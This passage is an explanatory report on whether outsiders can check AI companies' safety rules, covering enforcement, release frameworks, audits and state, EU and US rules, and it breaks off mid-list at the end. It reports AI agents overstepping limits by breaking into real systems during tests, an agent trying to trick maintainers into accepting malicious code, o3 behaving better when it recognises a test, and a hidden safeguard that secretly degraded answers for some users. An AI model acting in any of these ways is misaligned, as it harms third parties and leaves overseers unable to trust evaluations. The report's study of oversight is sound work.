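# Can Outsiders Check AI Companies' Private Safety Rules? External Review, Enforcement Data and the Record of Self-Regulation

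## How AI companies make and enforce their own safety rules

Companies that build large AI models also write most of the rules on how people may use them and when a new model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each set out their rules in two main documents. The usage policy lists what users may not do. The safety framework explains how the company tests its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and how it decides whether to release them. Company staff and software apply the rules, investigate suspected breaches and impose penalties. Together, the rules, decisions and penalties make up the company's private safety regime. California and the European Union now impose legal duties on parts of this regime, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers those duties separately.

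Outsiders have little part in drafting the rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counted 127 distinct prohibitions across the usage policies of 30 developers. Anthropic had 69, OpenAI had 46, and the search company Perplexity had 12. Corporate customers, unlike individuals, can sometimes negotiate looser terms.

A company can also rewrite its rules. Anthropic put out nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Under the first, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits itself to the industry-wide standard only in certain scenarios, for instance when it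 has a clear lead. The argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that a careful company that stops while others carry on may leave the world less safe. Whatever one thinks of that argument, anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its rules first has to ask which version applied on the day. (Anthropic does publish a log of the changes.)

AI companies make decisions about users, models and incidents under their private safety rules. They decide whether to ban a user's account, refuse a request or revoke access. They also decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether to release it. When something goes wrong, they determine what happened and whom to tell. Decisions about users are far more numerous than decisions about releases. Anthropic banned over a million accounts in half a year, while a handful of executives decide on major releases, which happen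 a few times a year.

### A decision about a user

Anthropic runs classifiers on conversations with Claude as they happen, to check for violations such as requests for help with malware. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these classifiers as versions of Claude that staff have prompted or trained to spot one type of violation each. OpenAI uses similar software, and its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists blocklists, reports from other people and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so Anthropic also uses software to summarise single interactions and then look for patterns in an account's summaries.

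A flag creates the first record. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company tracks violations by user and customer, and software acts or requests human review when the figures pass thresholds that staff keep adjusting. Neither company's published procedure lets the user see the flag, the score behind it or the threshold.

After content is flagged, the mildest enforcement action is for software to add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. This changes the model's answer, but the user sees almost no sign of the intervention. In more serious cases, the company can block the answer, issue a warning, or suspend or close the account. A person may or may not look at the case first. OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

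Notice to users is just as uncertain. OpenAI "may" notify the user, with details and reasons. Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes break the rules. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the warnings depend on violations across the whole account. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to give worse answers to people it detected working on the development of language models, without telling them. After complaints, Anthropic dropped the hidden version and promised visible safeguards. Leodex is a minor outlet, so the details deserve some caution, but the case illustrates a gap in enforcement, because users cannot appeal a decision they do not know about.

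A user who does know can appeal. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or support request, after which it "may reassess". It reverses the action if the appeal succeeds, and it may act against people who misuse the complaints process. At Anthropic, the user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, and the Safeguards team investigates. That team also designs the usage policy and helps build the detection systems. Neither company promises a turnaround time on these pages, and neither procedure lets users appeal to an outside body.

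After an appeal, the company has the conversation, the flag, any reviewer's notes and the outcome. The user has any notice they received and can export their own data, but Anthropic may restrict that export depending on the violation, so a banned user may not have the conversation in dispute. The public sees totals at most. In 2024 Klyman reported that, of 14 developers in an earlier set of transparency reports, 8 disclosed whether they allow appeals and 7 disclosed whether they give users a justification.

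### A decision about a release

Release decisions are much better documented. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for dangerous capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route without precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at either threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development.

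The process begins with automated tests, for which staff have set in advance the scores that suggest a model has crossed a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing. It considers the scores but makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, more testing or different conditions.

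OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair are appointed by the company's leadership, only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI documents the reports and the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, OpenAI publishes an account of the tests, the results and the reasons for release, but it may redact or shorten that account.

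GPT-6 Astra took this path in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it did. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

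OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company, at the Critical threshold, to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI settled its Critical standard, which the September post does not date, and on what work on Astra went on before then. OpenAI had also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

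Anthropic arranges the same steps differently. Its main document is a Risk Report, published every three to six months and covering all its released models, with extra analyses when a new model is significantly more capable. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in choosing directors, normally receive the report and the internal criticism afterwards. They must approve beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Anthropic gives the public a redacted version and acknowledges each redaction.

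### A decision about an incident

In 2026 OpenAI agents that were running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no monitoring on the model involved, so it had no live alerts to start from when it worked out what had happened. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. This requires about 20% more computing and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

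The process for handling incidents is less settled than the process for a ban or a release. Someone has to notice the incident and reconstruct events from logs, and then managers decide whether the company broke its own rules and whom to tell. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and said, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. When an Anthropic employee reports a suspected breach of the framework, the company documents the report and its findings and updates the board every quarter. If the report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

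### Reading, verifying and deciding afresh

External review means any examination of a company's safety decisions by people it does not employ, but those who call for it can have different things in mind. A small case at Anthropic helps to separate them. In October 2024, the company admitted to several lapses under its first framework in a log of policy changes that it still keeps online (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

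An outsider who reads that statement learns only what Anthropic chose to disclose. With access to internal records, an outsider could verify it, using dated test logs to confirm the three days and the internal report to see which techniques were missing and whether the list of lapses was complete. To establish that the risk was minimal, however, someone would have to rerun the tests properly and check whether the model still fell below the threshold.

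The same distinction applies to bans. Anyone can read the published totals. A verifier could draw a sample of case files and check that each contains a flag, a reason and a notice, and that the files add up to the totals. Someone deciding the case afresh would read the conversation and judge whether the user broke the rule. A company can pass every verification check and still be wrong in most of its cases, because the verifier checks whether decisions are properly recorded, not whether they are correct.

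About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Under certain conditions, its framework also provides for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, who may publish their disagreement with the company's conclusions. These reviewers come closer to reconsidering the decision itself, but they only give an opinion, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

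### The two errors

Any system for enforcing these rules will sometimes act against innocent people and miss guilty ones, because the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or an attacker looking for a way in.

A classifier turns such evidence into a score, and the company acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate work. Because honest users vastly outnumber dishonest ones, catching a little more misuse can mean flagging many more honest users. If 1,000 of a million accounts were misusing the service, for example, honest accounts would outnumber them 999 to 1.

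| Threshold | Guilty accounts caught | Guilty accounts missed | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags 60% of guilty, 0.1% of innocent) | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Low (flags 90% of guilty, 1% of innocent) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |

Moving to the low threshold catches 300 more wrongdoers but also flags about 9,000 more innocent accounts, or about 30 for each extra wrongdoer caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. Many people would accept it to stop someone getting help with a pandemic virus, but it looks absurd for spam.

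OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off with Astra. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that its safeguards may block legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this friction partly affects agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. Strict rules can do damage in other fields too. Klyman's examples include services that try to make drug use less dangerous, and safety researchers who risk a ban for testing a model's defences.

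Better detection can reduce both errors at once because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly before anyone picks a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones. According to the September 1 post, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, against 59% for Sol, but the post doesn't give the rate at which Astra refused legitimate cyber requests. Without that rate, the higher score doesn't show that detection improved, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

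A company deciding whether to release a model can make the same two kinds of error, by holding back a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. The company loses revenue if it holds back a safe model, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people outside the company. With user bans, even a perfect record of appeals would reveal only one kind of error, because wrongly banned users can complain but users who got away with breaking the rules will not.

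## The arguments for and against independent review

The case for external review starts from who holds the information and who gains from the answer. It runs like this:

1. An AI company knows more than anyone else about how it reached its decisions.
2. It gains from some answers, such as "this model is safe to release", and loses from others.
3. The people who suffer from its mistakes usually cannot see them, so they cannot contradict the company.
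4. A company in that position would give much the same assurance whether its decisions were good or bad.

If all this holds, outsiders learn very little from the company's assurance. To learn more, they need someone who can see the records and has no stake in the result. This is true even if companies don't lie, because a careless company can publish the same assurance as an honest one, and readers can't tell them apart.

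### How well the premises hold

Companies know most about their own records, such as the file behind a ban. But the banned user knows better than the company why they made the request, and companies can know surprisingly little about their own models, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites safety problems that British and American government institutes found in tests before release and that the developers then fixed. So an outsider may find things the company has missed, as well as check what it reports.

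The company's interest is clearest in decisions about releases. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. A company may ban too few users because each ban loses a paying customer, or too many if it fears a serious attack carried out with its model, which could cost it far more. Companies also publish findings that hurt them: OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and Anthropic admitted that it had finished some tests late. Those admissions count in their favour, but outsiders can't know how many unwelcome findings stayed private.

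There is good evidence that victims often don't notice. Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A banned user knows about the ban, but someone whose savings a criminal stole with a chatbot's help will probably never learn that the chatbot was involved.

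A company's statements are therefore useful as evidence mainly when they go against its interest or when others can check them, and least useful when the company is offering reassurance about matters nobody else can see.

### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for companies to publish more, because many key details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. For example, a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could itself help that person. A test score means little unless readers know the conditions of the test, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Published summaries often omit those conditions, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

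Brundage and colleagues expect this gap to widen. Companies may keep some dangerous models for their own staff or a few customers, so the public cannot test them. They may also publish less about risks as criminals and governments learn to exploit such information.

An older argument in economics suggests the opposite. Grossman and Milgrom reasoned that customers will treat silence as a bad sign, so a firm with a good product will disclose its quality. The next-best firm then has to do the same, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts this argument and explains that it may fail for AI because companies can attract users by seeming trustworthy, without giving them facts they can verify. The argument also depends on customers knowing what a company could have disclosed. Few users will have noticed, for example, that OpenAI left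 out how often Astra refused legitimate cyber requests.

Publishing that number, or totals of bans, appeals and reversals, probably wouldn't help an attacker. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold such simple counts, though it is a strong reason to let reviewers see weapons tests in private. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to publish more. Someone would still have to check that the published counts were right.

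### Customers, insurers and courts

External review would add cost for little gain if other forces already kept AI companies careful. Large customers can ask hard questions and take their business elsewhere, but most can't test a model's safety themselves. A company that spends little on safety can therefore make the same claims as one that spends a lot. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, put little priority on selling to businesses. Many of the people a dangerous release would harm are not customers of any AI company.

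Insurers have a direct interest in preventing expensive accidents. But some have so far excluded AI from their policies because its risks are new, possibly catastrophic and hard to price. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply the standardised data that insurers need. If they are right, insurance cannot replace external review, because it depends on it.

Lawsuits are also a weak check, because courts haven't settled what standard of care to expect from an AI company, and a victim who doesn't know that a company made a mistake won't sue. Audits might make liability work better by recording what the company knew and did before the harm occurred. A careful company could also use that record to show a court that it had taken reasonable steps.

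### When an honest company would choose review

Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, worked out when reputation is enough and when an honest seller should pay for outside certification. They used the eBay market for Pokémon cards, where buyers can't inspect a card before they pay. A seller can pay an independent grader, describe the card's condition for free, or make no claim.

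In the model, a good card is worth V and a bad one is worth nothing. If the seller makes no claim, buyers pay π₀V, where π₀ is the chance that the card is good. If buyers believe a seller's own claim, they pay V. A seller who lies loses φρ in future business, where ρ is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and φ sets how much a lie hurts. A lie doesn't pay when V − φρ is less than π₀V, or in other words when

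V < φρ / (1 − π₀)

Kido and Ohtsubo use π₀ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 as illustrative values. With these values, buyers can fully believe a seller with a perfect reputation about cards worth up to 0.71, but a seller with a reputation of 0.2 only about cards worth up to 0.14. Buyers discount claims about cards worth more than that. An honest seller does better by paying the grader's fee, c, once the card's value, V, is greater than (φρ + c) / (1 − π₀), where ρ is the seller's reputation. With a fee of 0.2, this threshold is 1.0 for the seller with the perfect reputation and 0.43 for the other.

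The 960,029 listings that Kido and Ohtsubo collected fit this pattern. Sellers used professional grading more often for valuable cards and when their own reputations were weaker. By analogy, an honest AI company should want external review when a lot depends on its claim and its reputation alone isn't enough to support it. One example is a new company bidding for a hospital contract. Another may be an established company releasing a model it has rated Critical.

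The analogy fails at an important point, because the model assumes that buyers find out about lies. A card buyer can inspect the card when it arrives, but a ChatGPT user can't inspect OpenAI's weapons tests. If buyers caught only one lie in ten, the expected penalty would fall to a tenth, and the limit for a seller with a perfect reputation would drop from 0.71 to 0.07. Reputation would then do very little to discourage lying, and an honest company would have more reason to seek certification.

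The fee for an audit is unlikely to put off a large company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a light audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Delay, exposure of secrets and the chance of an embarrassing finding probably matter more. A careless rival can avoid all of these by refusing review, so Brundage and colleagues want wide participation. They suggest that governments require audits before buying AI services for fields such as health and defence.

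### Leaks

Independent reviewers need access that attackers may want to steal. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The key gave access only to public models. METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its own tests use so much computing that heavy traffic looked normal.

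The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a flaw in one of those systems could have exposed sensitive model output that staff had accidentally put in the wrong database. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never reached the data.

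Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. Financial auditors and prospective buyers read a company's secrets under strict agreements, sometimes in closed environments and with each team seeing only part of the material. METR's experience only partly supports this reply. When attackers stole a researcher's key in March, internal barriers held because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. The barriers failed in May because sensitive data had ended up outside them. Better technology might help, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have so far tried software that keeps each side's information confidential during testing only on small systems outside production.

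Another worry is that attackers will learn where the limits lie. If a company announced that it reviews an account after five flags, a careful criminal would stop at four. The company therefore has good reason not to publish the number, but a reviewer can read it in confidence and report only whether the company applied it consistently. A reviewer can also judge whether the company blacked out a passage to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment.

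### Tests that reached real systems

Outside testing can also harm people who have no part in it. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. All three of Anthropic's incidents involved a test environment from Irregular, a security company that runs hacking exercises for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but neither company had noticed that the environment was connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a live database and several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs.

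On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's exercises. The fictional target had the same name as a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the overlap to human error and traces the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue, so those incidents shouldn't count as unrelated failures.

AISI deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and a maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It contained the incident within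 about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved and had no monitoring designed to watch the test live.

These incidents show that testing powerful models can be dangerous, whoever does it. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open connection. The danger comes from running models without safeguards, which reviewers don't need to do when they sample ban files or read the minutes of a release decision. Ban files do, however, contain private conversations that need protecting.

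The organisations involved responded by asking for more outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate. METR had access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. AISI also plans a review by METR. OpenAI promised to re-examine how it handles requests from outside testers for internet access or weaker safeguards.

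### Skill and speed

AISI's mistakes raise the question of whether reviewers are good enough. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face breach. The same article notes that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published some of its prompts, so its critics at least had something to examine.

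Brundage and colleagues concede that qualified auditors are scarce and that many experts own shares in AI companies. They suggest accrediting auditors, training academics and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. For now, METR does much of the work. Its staff investigated the Hugging Face breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and it has also taken on Anthropic's incidents and is discussing AISI's. Some reviews require patience more than rare skill, such as checking that a ban file contains a reason and a notice.

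Speed matters most when harm is under way, but independent review doesn't have to slow the response. A company that sees an account attacking a hospital can ban the account at once and let a reviewer examine the decision later. Releasing a model is harder to undo, so a review can prevent harm only if it comes first. But if the model would help people fix security flaws, waiting for the review delays those fixes.

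Outside testers can work quickly. Irregular typically delivers results in 48 to 72 hours, after running at least thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame its mistakes on these deadlines, but they can't leave much time for checking. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and a real attack is hard for monitoring software to detect among so many simulated ones.

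### Capture

Reviewers depend on AI companies for access and sometimes for money, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A company that can choose its reviewer may also look for a lenient one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the firms they certify. It gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices.

Milder signs of closeness between reviewers and companies are easy to find. METR showed its August account of the security incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback. This is reasonable when the companies' secrets are at stake, and METR disclosed it, but readers can't judge the changes. People who argue for audits can have interests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and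 other organisations that could gain from more auditing.

The usual answer to capture is to set rules for reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. They also propose an oversight body, modelled on the one the United States created after Enron, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest remain a problem in financial auditing despite such reforms. Rules like these would probably reduce capture without ending it.

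### False comfort

A weak audit may be worse than no audit if it makes people less careful. Suppose that 30% of companies have sound safeguards and that a reviewer passes all of them. If the reviewer also passes 10% of the other companies, a company that passes has an 81% chance of being sound. If the reviewer passes 50% of the others, that chance is only 46%. A customer can't tell from the words "independently reviewed" which kind of reviewer did the work. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model, the grader never passes a bad card, and no auditor of AI companies is likely to be that accurate.

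AI models are also difficult to review because some can recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed statements about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with access only to o3's answers couldn't have run this experiment and might have accepted the lower figure as accurate.

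Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to see a model's raw reasoning and internal states. It argues that isolated test environments could protect company secrets, but leaves the technical details to future research. Deeper access makes an audit more reliable, but it also gives thieves more reason to attack the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also propose labeling each audit with an assurance level, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. In their example, an auditor reports that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A careful reader will see how limited that finding is, but the company may well omit the evaluation's length when it advertises the result. The danger grows if governments reward the label itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in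 return for shallow audits.

Reasoning about what a company knows and what it stands to gain can show that its own word is weak evidence, but not how often real reviewers catch bad decisions or whether companies change course in response.

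## What laws and pledges let outsiders see

Measuring how often AI companies decide well requires records, and laws and public pledges determine which records outsiders are entitled to see, though what companies do may differ a good deal. As of December 2026, nearly all of these laws and pledges concern catastrophic risks from the largest models. Only the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to count complaints and reversals, and legislators wrote it for social media and online marketplaces, not chatbots.

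### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

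Each company decides what its framework promises. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the duty to follow the framework restricts companies most when their promises are specific, every company has a reason to keep its framework vague.

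If a company's framework promises a round of tests every six months and the company finishes three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary rules, it could now be in breach of California's SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million, but the attorney general would first have to learn of the delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI wants tougher rules than California's, but Akerman, a commercial law firm, found the same gap in both California's law and New York's.

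Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful about SB 53. They see it as a way to produce evidence for later policy while companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. They concede that California still has to get better at evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.) The law protects employees who report dangers, so a breach has some chance of coming out if many staff know about it, but much less if only two or three managers do.

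New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes much the same duties. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who help fund it, but the law does not require audits. The legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

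### Reports that only governments read

The most informative documents under these laws often go only to officials. In California, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Large developers in California also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models the public may never hear of.

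Californians cannot obtain the incident reports through public records requests. The state shares them with legislators and the governor, but may redact those copies (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of incidents and whistleblower reports, but ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that the summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Readers will be able to see roughly how many incidents developers reported, but not which developers had them or whether they handled them well.

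The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there were no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met the conditions for deception. The law did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, but it did so voluntarily.

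The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show some other way of complying. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model's risks, normally by release. They must also tell the office about serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing these regimes, treats the EU model report as the most complete record available because it includes evaluations and security reviews by independent outsiders.

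The code requires outside evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The public gets summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office therefore sees much more than anyone else in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

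The US federal government has arranged to see models before release but tells the public very little. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a model comes out. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A group led by the National Security Agency had to write a framework for this access, and government staff test the models on classified benchmarks. De Mooy (2026) reported in August, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, that the White House had decided to keep the framework secret.

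The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that refuses to take part breaks no law. But De Mooy suspects that companies take part because refusing would hurt them more. In the weeks after the order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. About 100 organisations, approved under unpublished criteria, had access to restricted models. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments. If so, outsiders lost a source of independent findings around the time that officials gained a new one.

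The risk of helping attackers may justify keeping the tests secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules for using them. De Mooy points out that export controls have long followed this approach, with the government publishing the technical thresholds that trigger a review but keeping its assessment methods classified. Twenty-eight groups asked for something similar on September 9 in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might withhold some passages but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which rarely agree about regulation.

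### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting a year later, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them annually. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls, identify material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

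*Show Your Work* calls this audit relatively modest because it checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe or the safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor reviewing Anthropic's late tests could report that they were late and go no further. Vague frameworks are a problem here too, because an auditor can't find a company in breach if it wrote only that it "may also solicit external expert input".

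OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, but several technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audits as premature. They argued that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work* replies that the state left about 18 months between signing the law and starting the audits, and that demand for audits will produce auditors and methods. The point about demand is plausible, since few firms will train staff for work that no client needs, but the first audits may still be poor.

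A company that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Carahsoft, a reseller of government technology. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for any company that the audit duty covers. Companies may worry more about the audit report, since Cooley warns its clients that an audit could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. That risk gives companies another reason to look for a lenient auditor.

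California has since adopted a different kind of compulsory audit. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits of their compliance with the law's child safety rules. Those rules include default limits on how long a child can chat. The auditor can therefore check a company against duties set by the state, not just against the company's own promises.

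### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced most of its terms. Each company promised four layers of control:

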